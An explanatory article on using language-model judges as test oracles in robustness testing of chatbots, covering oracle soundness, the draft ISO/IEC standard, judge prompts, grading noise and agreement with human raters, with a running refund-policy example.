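# Language model judges in robustness testing: how reliable are their verdicts?

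## Why robustness tests on free text need a judge

A language model judge is a language model that decides whether another model's output is acceptable, or which of two outputs is better. Developers and researchers use judges to grade summaries, chatbot replies and other text for which no answer key exists. One use is robustness testing, in which a tester deliberately changes a system's input and checks whether the system still behaves acceptably.

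Suppose an online shop runs a chatbot, and the shop gives full refunds within 30 days of purchase. A customer writes, "I bought a jacket from you 13 days ago and it doesn't fit. Can I get a refund?" The chatbot replies, "Yes. You can return the jacket within 30 days of purchase for a full refund." A tester then sends the same question with a few letters swapped: "I bougth a jacket form you 13 days ago and it dosen't fit. Can I get a refudn?" The chatbot now replies, "Since you bought it less than a month ago, send it back and we'll repay the whole price." A shop assistant would accept either reply, but a program that compares them character by character would report a failure.

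The chatbot in this example is the tested model. The swapped letters are a perturbation, a deliberate change to the input that should not make the model behave worse. Rewordings and attacks are also perturbations. The tester has to make sure that the perturbation does not change what the question asks. If the software had swapped the digits in "13 days", the customer would have been asking about a jacket bought 31 days ago, and the right answer would have changed to no. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark for sensitivity to prompt wording, checked for this problem. Human annotators judged whether a perturbation had damaged a question so much that its original answer was no longer correct, and the language model GPT-5 made the same judgement on 2,400 items. GPT-5 found five damaged questions, about 0.2%, but it disagreed with the annotators on 6% of the items that both had assessed, so the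 true share could be much higher.

### Test oracles and their errors

Software engineers use the term test oracle for whatever decides whether a test has passed or failed. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys several decades of work on the oracle problem, which is the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. A program that squares numbers is easy to check, because the output must equal the input times itself. Most programs don't have such an exact specification, so even though tools can generate thousands of test inputs for them, a person has to look at the results.

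Barr and colleagues treat an oracle D as a function that takes the record of a test, a, and returns true (acceptable) or false. It may be undefined for some tests, and a probabilistic version returns a number between 0 and 1. They set it against an ideal oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer and which nobody has outside trivial cases. Two properties follow:

- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a): whatever the oracle accepts really is acceptable.
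- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a): the oracle accepts everything that is acceptable.

An unsound oracle passes bad behaviour. If the chatbot had promised a refund within 90 days and the oracle had passed the reply, the oracle would have missed a failure. An incomplete oracle raises false alarms by rejecting good behaviour, as the character-by-character comparison did above. In general, no oracle is both sound and complete. Cem Kaner concludes in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* that an oracle is a heuristic, which helps a tester decide but sometimes points to the wrong decision. Since G is unavailable, researchers usually measure an oracle's errors against a person's verdict, called the human label.

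There is a way to test without knowing the right answer to any single input. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the outputs of several runs should relate to one another. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the exponential function: whatever the correct value for 0.3 may be, multiplying it by the value for −0.3 must give 1. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general form as an implication between a relation on the inputs and a relation on the outputs:

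R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the tested model. In the refund test, the input relation is "x₂ is x₁ with typos" and the output relation is "the two replies are equivalent". The tester needs a way to decide whether the two replies are equivalent, but doesn't need an answer key.

### What the draft ISO/IEC standard asks for

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover this kind of testing in their 24029 series. Part 1 (2021) is an overview. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which use mathematical proofs about a network, and its introductory example is an image classifier that picks one label from a fixed set. Part 3 covers statistical methods and is the part that matters for a test like the one on refunds. It is still a draft, DIS 24029-3, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), dated 8 December 2025. The vote on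 it closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO/IEC still list it as under development at that stage, so its wording can change.

Two of the draft's definitions bear on the refund test. Stability is the ability of a system to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". Sensitivity is looser: the output may move when the input changes, provided that it stays within a certain neighbourhood, and the term also covers changes in the model's confidence. (Statisticians use the word differently. The sensitivity of a judge is the share of real failures that it catches, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. Applied to a judge, "sensitivity" always has this statistical meaning.)

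To measure either property directly, the tester perturbs many inputs, marks each test as passed or failed, and computes the percentage that failed. ISO/IEC require the organisation to fix a threshold beforehand, on the basis of the task, the context of use and existing good practice. The system counts as robust in the respect under test if

failed tests ÷ all tests < threshold.

With a threshold of 5%, a chatbot that fails 32 of 1,000 typo tests passes, because its failure rate is 3.2%. Fixing the threshold in advance stops an organisation from choosing one that its system happens to meet. However, the rule doesn't check whether each test was correctly marked as a pass or fail, and the oracle that marks them can be wrong in both of the ways described above.

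For text, ISO/IEC take their examples from CheckList, a method for testing the language systems of its time, which *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced. Its invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping two neighbouring letters or adding a random web address to a tweet. Its directional test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

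| System and task | Output | Perturbation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, sentiment | Label with a probability | Two letters swapped | 5.6% |
| Google, sentiment | Label with a probability | Two letters swapped | 10.2% |
| Amazon, sentiment | Label with a probability | Two letters swapped | 10.4% |
| Google, sentiment | Label with a probability | Negative phrase added | 34.6% |
| BERT, reading comprehension | Short answer to a question about a passage | Two letters swapped in the question | 11.6% |

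For every system in the table, a few lines of code can serve as the oracle. A sentiment classifier returns positive, negative or neutral, so the code only has to check whether two labels match. Ribeiro and colleagues still allowed some tolerance in the invariance tests on sentiment, where a system failed only if its label changed and the probability also moved by more than 0.1. In the draft standard's terms, 0.1 is the size of the neighbourhood. It is easy to set because probabilities are numbers, and the distance between two numbers is clear.

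### Why exact comparison fails for a generator

A chatbot returns text rather than a label or a probability. It writes this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. Identical prompts can therefore lead to different replies, as *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out. A tester who sent the refund question twice without typos might see the exact comparison fail. Switching off the randomness would make repeated runs more alike, but a question with typos is a different input and can still lead to different wording. Nearly every chatbot would fail nearly every test under a literal reading of the stability definition, so the failure percentage would carry no information about robustness.

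The sensitivity definition looks more promising, since two well-phrased replies with the same content should lie in the same neighbourhood, but it needs a measure of distance between texts, which ISO/IEC do not define. They leave the organisation to specify the behaviour it expects under perturbation. There is also no single correct text to measure from. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness in such systems as "distributional rather than point-valued", so a range of replies can be right. That range also depends on the reader, because a product manager and a technical lead may need different answers to the same query.

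Cho and colleagues distinguish two kinds of equivalence for this reason. Syntactic equivalence means having the same form, which suits tasks with a few fixed labels. Free-form answers need semantic equivalence, which means having the same meaning in any form. To check semantic equivalence automatically, they used a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scored how similar the two embeddings were. They counted two texts as equivalent if the score exceeded 0.8. They chose this cut-off after inspecting preliminary results by hand. It kept 75% of the genuine failures and missed the rest in order to reduce false alarms.

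They then ran 561,267 tests on three language models across four tasks: question answering, sentiment analysis, extracting relations between named things, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On average, 18% of the tests raised an alarm. The researchers read 937 of these alarms and found that only about 60% were real faults. The embedding score cannot explain all the false alarms, since some of the tasks had fixed labels and Cho and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to general limits of metamorphic testing on language. Still, an oracle whose alarms are wrong four times in ten is too inaccurate to distinguish a 4% failure rate from a 6% one.

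### Word overlap, human readers and the judge

Instead of counting failures, the ISO/IEC draft also allows testers to score the system on ordinary inputs, score it again on perturbed ones, and compare the drop with a threshold fixed in advance. For scoring language tasks, the draft refers to ISO/IEC 23282, another unfinished standard, which was open for comment as a draft from 6 September to 4 November (ISO/IEC, 2026). It gives no such reference for counting failures, where the tester passes or fails each response. Neither method includes a rule for deciding whether two free texts are equally acceptable.

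The table of contents of DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German edition of the 23282 draft, lists automatic metrics for generated text and a separate chapter on human evaluation. The metrics include BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and word sequences that an output shares with a reference text, and embedding-based metrics such as BERTScore.

On the refund test, word overlap can rank a wrong reply above a correct one. If the chatbot's first reply is the reference, the second reply shares only three of its 15 words: "you", "the" and "a". A third reply, identical to the first except that it promises a refund within 90 days instead of 30, shares 14. The third reply misstates the shop's policy and the second applies it correctly, yet the third scores far higher because "30" counts no more than any other word. Changing the cut-off would not help, because the wrong reply would still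 score higher.

Human readers do not have this difficulty, and Barr and colleagues regard people as the last resort when no automatic oracle is adequate, but there are often too many outputs to read. At one minute per test, reading everything that Cho and colleagues ran would take more than 9,000 hours. The 937 alarms they did read were less than 1% of the roughly 100,000 that their tests produced. A tester cannot always design the tests to need little reading. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes two ways of making wrong answers for a test collection. If a program makes a fixed edit to a correct answer, comparing the two strings confirms that the edit took effect. If a language model writes a fluent wrong answer from scratch, there is no original to compare it with. In one collection built the second way, a fault was found only after four rounds of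 checks and a reading by hand, whereas a string comparison caught the same type of fault at once in a collection built the first way.

So testers hand the reading to a second language model. This judge receives the text, a plain-language description of what counts as acceptable, and instructions on the form of its verdict, which may be a pass or fail, a score or a preference between two texts. It costs far less than a human reader, and the tester can move it from refunds to medical summaries by rewriting the instructions, with no new code or training. Language models are more often used in testing to write checks than to act as judges. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviews 83 studies and sorts them by the source of the oracle's authority. In 65 of them the model wrote a check for some other mechanism to run, and in only 16 was it the judge itself. Written checks suit ordinary software,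 where a condition can be put into code. It is hard to code a check for whether a reasonable customer would take two replies to mean the same, but a judge can at least attempt it.

The judge's instructions determine what the test measures. If the judge only checks whether the two refund replies agree, the test measures stability, and a chatbot that promised 90 days both times would pass. To catch that error, the judge needs to be given the shop's policy and check each reply against the 30-day limit.

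## How a judge compares two outputs

### From prompt to verdict

A tester uses a judge by sending it a prompt and reading its response. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of the field, write this as

R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ)

where J is the judge, C₁ to Cₙ are the outputs in the prompt, and R is the verdict. In single-output grading n is 1, and in pairwise comparison it is 2. Besides the description of what counts as acceptable, called the rubric, the prompt usually contains the input that the tested model received and sometimes a reference answer. For single-output grading in the refund test, the prompt could be:

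> You are checking a reply that an online shop's chatbot sent to a customer.
>
> Shop policy: customers get a full refund if they return an item within 30 days of purchase.
>
> The reply is acceptable if it correctly tells the customer whether a refund is possible and does not contradict the policy. Ignore differences in wording, length and tone.
>
> Customer's question: {question}
>
> Chatbot's reply: {reply}
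>
> Explain your decision in one or two sentences. Then write PASS or FAIL on a new line.

A program inserts the question and the chatbot's first reply into the prompt and sends it to the judge. It then sends the prompt again with the second reply, in a separate conversation, so that the first grade cannot affect the second. Both prompts should contain the question without typos, because the typos are meant to test the chatbot, not the judge.

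The policy in this prompt serves as a reference answer. Without one, the judge has to work out the right answer itself, and the outputs can mislead it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare two models' answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 comparisons. It did so in six when told to solve the problem first, and in three when given an answer it had produced separately.

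The judge explains its decision before giving the verdict, as in the prompts that Zheng and colleagues published. A language model chooses each token based on the tokens before it, so an explanation that comes first can still change the verdict. The program then searches the response for PASS or FAIL, which does not always work. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports a pilot study in which about 24% of the responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro had no readable verdict. The model had an unusually small reasoning budget and tended to repeat itself until it hit the length limit. Ayyagari then made the judges fill in a form with a verdict field, and at least 99.8% of the verdicts were valid. If a verdict is missing, the tester should run the judge again, because counting it as a FAIL would penalize the chatbot for the judge's error.

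The robustness verdict depends on both grades. If both replies pass, the chatbot has withstood the typos. If the first passes and the second fails, this is a robustness failure. If both fail, the chatbot was already wrong without the typos, and the tester should report this case separately.

Many judges give a score instead of a pass or fail, so the tester has to choose a cut-off. A cut-off that suits one judge may not suit another. Ayyagari had several judges score the same answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions written by Zheng and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average score of 9.58 out of 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 7.64. Finer scales are also harder to apply. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) used Qwen 2.5 to grade students' short answers to science questions. Its grades matched the reference grades in 76% of cases with two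 possible grades and 57% with five. Guessing succeeds more often with two grades, but agreement corrected for chance also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34.

### Same, better or acceptable

A tester who puts both replies into one prompt can ask the judge three different questions about them:

- Do the two replies mean the same?
- Is one better than the other?
- Are both acceptable?

Suppose the chatbot answers the clean question with "Yes. You can return the jacket within 30 days of purchase for a full refund", and the misspelled one with "Yes. You have 17 days left to return the jacket for a full refund." The replies differ in meaning because the second gives the customer's own deadline and leaves out the general rule. Both are acceptable, and the second is arguably better because it saves the customer from counting days. The table shows this pair and three others.

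| Reply to the clean question | Reply to the question with typos | Same meaning? | Which is better? | Both acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund within 30 days of purchase | Refund within the next 17 days | No | The second | Yes |
| Refund within 90 days of purchase | The same promise in other words | Yes | Neither | No |
| Refund within 60 days of purchase | Refund within 90 days of purchase | No | The first | No |
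| Refund within 30 days of purchase | Refund within 90 days of purchase | No | The first | No |

The last two rows have the same three answers, but only the last row is a robustness failure. In the row above it, the chatbot had the policy wrong before anyone added typos. So even if a judge answers all three questions correctly, the tester still needs a grade for each reply.

The question about meaning is still useful when the tester has no answer key. Cho and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 had to decide whether "A man is playing at a concert" follows from "A man is playing the flute into the microphone." It answered that the first sentence neither follows from the second nor contradicts it. When given reworded versions of both sentences, it answered that the first does follow. Only one of these answers can be right, so the difference reveals a fault. But two different chatbot replies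 can both be right, as in the first row of the table, in which case the difference isn't evidence of a fault.

### What a tie means

Pairwise prompts usually let the judge declare a tie, which means that it found neither output better. Two excellent replies can tie, and so can two replies that both promise 90 days. Researchers can also record a tie that the judge didn't declare. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. Li and colleagues interpret such a tie as a sign that the judge cannot confidently tell the outputs apart.

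Winning a comparison doesn't show that an output is acceptable. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, two assistants had to say whether bananas cost the most, given that oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas. Both wrongly said this was false. GPT-4, as the judge, called both answers accurate and picked the second because it was clearer. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the same question separately, it answered correctly.

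Ties are also not always transitive. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports cases in which a judge rates x equal to y and y equal to z, but not x equal to z. If a tester adds typos in stages, each reply could tie with the one before it even though the last is clearly worse than the first. The tester should therefore compare every reply with the original one. A tester who wants to keep both replies in one prompt can also remove the ambiguity of a tie by replacing the usual options with "both acceptable", "only the first", "only the second" and "neither".

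### Single-output grading and pairwise comparison

Zheng and colleagues expected that single scores might miss subtle differences between two answers and might shift more than pairwise verdicts when the tester changes the judge. They expected pairwise comparison to scale poorly, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) examined another difference, which is how easily irrelevant features can sway the judge. The researchers prepared 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions, such as to answer in exactly three paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote the responses, and the researchers checked with code that they followed all three instructions. GPT-4 also rewrote these responses to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering while still following the instructions. The judges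 were told to assess only the formatting, so the right verdict on an original and its rewritten version was a tie. In pairwise comparison the judges could choose a tie, and the researchers combined the results from both orders. In single-output grading the judges scored each response from 1 to 7, and equal scores counted as a tie.

A second experiment used pairs of answers from MT-Bench. The researchers recorded which answer each judge preferred, then had another model, o3-mini, rewrite the losing answer in one of the three styles without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes. They counted how often the judge switched to the rewritten answer.

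| Judge | Ties on equally good responses, pairwise | Ties on equally good responses, single scores | Switches after a change of style, pairwise | Switches after a change of style, single scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4% | 84.6% | 33% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 93.2% | 38% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 6.5% | 86.5% | 38% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.3% | 88.0% | 32% | 9% |

A judge that gave every response the same score would also produce many ties and few switches. Tripathi and colleagues therefore tested the two larger judges on responses that broke one, two or all three of the instructions. With either method, these judges could usually tell which response had followed the instructions. When the faulty response was also assertive, accuracy dropped sharply in pairwise comparisons, especially if the response broke only one or two instructions, but barely changed with single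 scores. All four judges are older open-weight models, so the gap between the two methods may be larger or smaller for current models.

These results favour single-output grading for the refund test. The chatbot words each reply afresh, so two acceptable replies will often differ in tone, and a pairwise judge may pick a winner for that reason alone. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a similar tendency in two OpenAI models. They tended to pick winners when given both answers side by side, even though their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale. Pairwise comparison is still useful for other purposes, such as finding out whether typos make replies slightly worse but still acceptable. A tester shouldn't derive one kind of verdict from the other, because *TrustJudge* also found outputs that won a direct comparison despite a lower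 score.

### How grading errors look like a change in behaviour

Single-output grading has a cost of its own. Every test needs two grades, and an error in either one can look like an effect of the typos. Suppose that both replies are acceptable, and that the judge wrongly fails an acceptable reply with probability e, independently each time. The grades differ if the judge gets exactly one of them wrong. It can fail the first reply and pass the second, with probability e(1 − e), or pass the first and fail the second, with probability (1 − e)e. The false-change rate is the sum of the two:

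P(grades differ) = 2e(1 − e)

With e = 0.10, this is 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18. A judge that is right about 90% of acceptable replies will therefore report a change in 18% of the pairs in which nothing important has changed. In half of these, the reply to the misspelled question appears to have become unacceptable, and in the other half it appears to have improved. The apparent failures alone, at 9%, would put a perfectly robust chatbot over a 5% threshold.

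The errors are unlikely to be fully independent. The same judge applies the same rubric to two replies to the same question, so whatever leads it to fail one of them may lead it to fail the other. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the formula becomes

P(grades differ) = 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ)

A correlation of 0.5 halves the false-change rate to 9%, and a correlation of 1 reduces it to zero. If the two errors never occurred together, the correlation would be negative and the rate would rise to 2e, or 20%.

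A positive correlation reduces the number of false changes but doesn't make the judge more accurate. At ρ = 1 the judge still fails 10% of acceptable replies, but it fails both replies in a pair, so the chatbot appears to have been wrong from the start. Shared errors can also hide real changes. A judge that overlooks time limits will pass both a reply that promises 30 days and one that promises 90, so the tester will see no change.

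### How often a judge contradicts itself

Some errors differ between the two grades because the judge is partly random. If a judge has a 90% chance of passing a certain reply, two runs on it will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). When the two replies are identical, the tester can avoid such disagreements by grading one and copying the grade to the other.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. They measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement. On SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source, Llama 3.1 scored 0.33, a DeepSeek-R1 model 0.63 and Qwen 3 0.79. On pairwise comparisons from MT-Bench, the same judges scored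 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen 3, the most consistent, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench cases.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the variation in two judges' verdicts but did not eliminate it. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at 0 the model should always choose the most probable one. Yagubyan ran the two judges 50 times on each of 29 pairs of deliberately similar answers, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same pair. At temperature 0, the share was 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, which may have caused some of this variation.

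Ayyagari kept the order fixed, set the temperature to 0 and ran each judge ten times. Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on about 5% of comparisons, and its ten verdicts were not all the same on 12.5% to 13.5% of comparisons. For other judges, disagreement between two runs ranged from 0.13% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 9.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, on one of the question sets). Newer models also varied in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), in which three judges graded 15 Thai bar exam answers three times at temperature 0. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

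The remaining variation probably arises because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch can slightly change the results of the calculation. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of a large model at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. When the company used software whose results do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical, but hosted models come with no guarantee of identical output.

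The contradictions occur mostly in close cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes Jev, a judge that gives the probability that an answer meets a criterion. When Jev judged a set of graded chemistry answers five times, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, all in cases where the average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. A tester can therefore expect few contradictions when a reply plainly promises 90 days and more when it is vague about the deadline.

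### What repeated judging can and cannot repair

A tester can run the judge several times on each reply and take the majority verdict, which reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose two judges each fail 10% of acceptable replies. The first has a 10% chance of failing any acceptable reply in any run. With three runs, its majority verdict is wrong only if at least two runs are wrong, which happens 2.8% of the time. The second judge always fails the same 10% of replies, perhaps because it misreads a certain phrase, so its majority verdict is still wrong 10% of the time no matter how many runs the tester does.

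Real judges make both kinds of error. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's SummaC experiment, a majority vote over three runs raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 72.3% for the DeepSeek model and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3. Most of the errors remained. Setting the temperature to 0 made the verdicts repeatable but lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is no more than the typical spread between single runs. A judge that wrongly fails a reply in 60% of its runs may fail it every time at temperature 0.

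More runs bring diminishing returns. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took three runs and reaching 95% took 11. For the 15 least stable pairs, even 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%. The majority of 50 runs can also be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that each judge had its own consistent tendency to score too high or too low, and concluded that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found two judges whose self-agreement exceeded 0.95 although both strongly favoured answers in a particular position.

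The rule for combining the runs also matters. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested a rule that passes a proof only if all three runs pass it. For two judges that had passed too many proofs, the rule raised agreement with the reference verdicts from 85.1% to 88.8% (GPT-OSS) and from 81.0% to 84.9% (Gemma). DeepSeek's errors were already balanced between wrong passes and wrong fails, and the rule did not improve on its best single run. The rule would make an overly strict judge worse. If each run independently fails 10% of acceptable replies, requiring three passes would fail about 27% of them.

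Repeated runs can also show which cases to hand to a person. Deng and colleagues ran their judge ten times on each student answer and kept its grade only if enough runs agreed. With two possible grades, a stricter requirement raised accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1%, while the share of answers the judge graded fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. Almost one in five of the grades kept under the stricter requirement was still wrong, even though nearly all the runs had agreed.

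Repeating the same prompt also can't show whether its wording affects the verdict. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning as the first and ran both 20 times on ten pairs of answers with each of the two judges. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 combinations of judge and answer pair.

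## Agreement between judges and human raters

A judge can give the same verdict on repeated runs and still be wrong. To check its verdicts, a tester has people label a sample of outputs and counts how often the judge agrees with them. The measured agreement depends heavily on which statistic the tester reports and which outputs are in the sample.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. Suppose people read 1,000 chatbot replies and fail 50 of them. A judge that passes every reply agrees with them on the other 950, so its percent agreement is 95% even though it misses all 50 failures.

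Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement to expect if the judge passed and failed replies at its usual rates but without regard to their content. If people fail a share h of the outputs and the judge fails a share j, then

p_e = hj + (1 − h)(1 − j)

For the judge that passes everything, h is 0.05 and j is 0, so p_e is 0.95. Observed agreement is also 0.95, which makes kappa 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers conventionally call values from 0.4 to 0.6 moderate and higher values substantial.

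The table compares this judge with two others on the same 1,000 replies.

| Judge | Failures caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Lenient | 10 | 0 | 96% | 0.32 |
| Careful | 40 | 30 | 96% | 0.65 |

Percent agreement is nearly the same for all three judges, whereas kappa ranks them sensibly. But kappa also depends on how common failures are. If half of the replies were failures and the careful judge caught and missed them at the same rates as before, its percent agreement would fall to 88% and its kappa would rise to 0.77. A tester therefore can't assume that a kappa from one set of outputs holds for another.

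### The MT-Bench study

The best-known agreement figures come from Zheng and colleagues, who tested in 2023 whether GPT-4 could replace human raters. Six models answered the MT-Bench questions. The researchers collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who each compared pairs of answers to at least 20 questions. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, both by comparing the two answers directly and by grading each one separately.

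Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters, such as GPT-4 and a person, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. They calculated it with and without ties. The table shows the results for the first part of each question.

| Raters compared | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and a person | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (single scores) and a person | 60% | 85% |
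| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

The study's main claim is that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, which matches how often people agree with each other. This claim uses the right-hand column, which excludes every comparison in which either rater chose a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. For pairwise GPT-4, this removed 484 of 1,343 votes, more than a third.

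Leaving out ties is reasonable when ranking chatbots, but in a robustness test a tie is often the correct pairwise verdict, because a harmless perturbation should lead to two equally acceptable replies. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often GPT-4 and a person agreed on a tie. They gave the same verdict in about 886 of the 1,343 votes (66%), including about 730 of the 859 votes without ties (85%). In the other 156 or so matches, both must have recorded a tie, which is only 32% of the 484 votes in which at least one of them did. The same calculation for two people gives about 27%.

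The study was not designed to measure agreement on ties. The instructions on the voting page were to use the tie button "sparsely", so some people may have picked a winner between answers they found equally good. Some of GPT-4's ties were contradictory verdicts. Still, the 85% figure does not measure whether a judge can recognize that two replies are equally acceptable.

Agreement was also higher when the two models differed more in quality. Excluding ties, it rose from 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. In a robustness test, both replies come from the same model, so agreement is probably closer to 70%.

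A judge that sides with the majority can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, so comparing the two rates slightly overstates the judge's reliability. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues therefore calculated how often the majority vote matched an individual's vote, which is the most any judge could achieve. This ceiling was 81% with ties and 90% without. GPT-4 came within five points of it without ties, but was 15 points below it with ties.

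When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanation may have included something they had missed, or it may just have been persuasive. The procedure could only increase agreement, because nobody saw a counterargument to a vote that already matched GPT-4's.

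The people in this study at least voted before they saw the judge's judgment. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns against the opposite order. It cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. If a tester collects human labels by asking people to confirm a judge's verdicts, the agreement rate will be high for the same reason.

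### Results by type of task

Later studies found that agreement varies widely between tasks. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025) compared the judgments of 11 models with human annotations in 20 datasets. The models were reliable on some tasks, but the results depended on the property being judged, the expertise of the human raters, and whether a person or a model had written the text. Deng and colleagues found that their judge of school science answers was generally more lenient than the reference grades and often graded irrelevant answers as partially correct.

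Expert subjects are even harder for language model judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice test, where the examining committee expected more than 90%. Another language model then graded the exam, and its grades differed substantially from the committee's.

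A judge may grade a response badly because it doesn't know the answer to the question. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 questions and reference answers written by finance professionals, plus 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. The researchers first corrected 15 of the 40 MT-Bench reference answers, which GPT-4 had written and which were wrong or had faulty reasoning. Six models answered all 200 questions, and each of the 1,200 responses received three human labels. A response with any error counted as incorrect.

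Five of the six models then acted as judges. Because these models had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table shows the kappa between each judge's verdicts and the human labels in single-output grading.

| Judge | No reference, judge knew the answer | No reference, judge did not | Human reference, judge knew the answer | Human reference, judge did not |
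|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, each judge agreed with the experts little more than chance would predict on the questions it had itself answered incorrectly. A human-written reference raised each judge's kappa on these questions to at least 0.56. The reference mattered more than model size, since Qwen 2.5 7B with a reference agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o did without one.

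A judge's own answer is a poor substitute for a reference known to be correct, because it helps only when it is right. In pairwise comparisons, giving GPT-4o its own answer as a reference raised kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others. This qualifies Zheng and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes on maths questions when it had its own solution to refer to.

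Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges references that people had edited to contain an error. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average kappa across the five judges was 0.69 with correct human references, 0.46 with no references and 0.21 with the faulty ones. When the references were GPT-4o answers that people had checked, it was 0.61. Checking a model's answers may therefore be enough, and it takes less work than writing new ones. In the refund test, a judge that receives an outdated version of the shop's policy could do worse than one that receives no policy.

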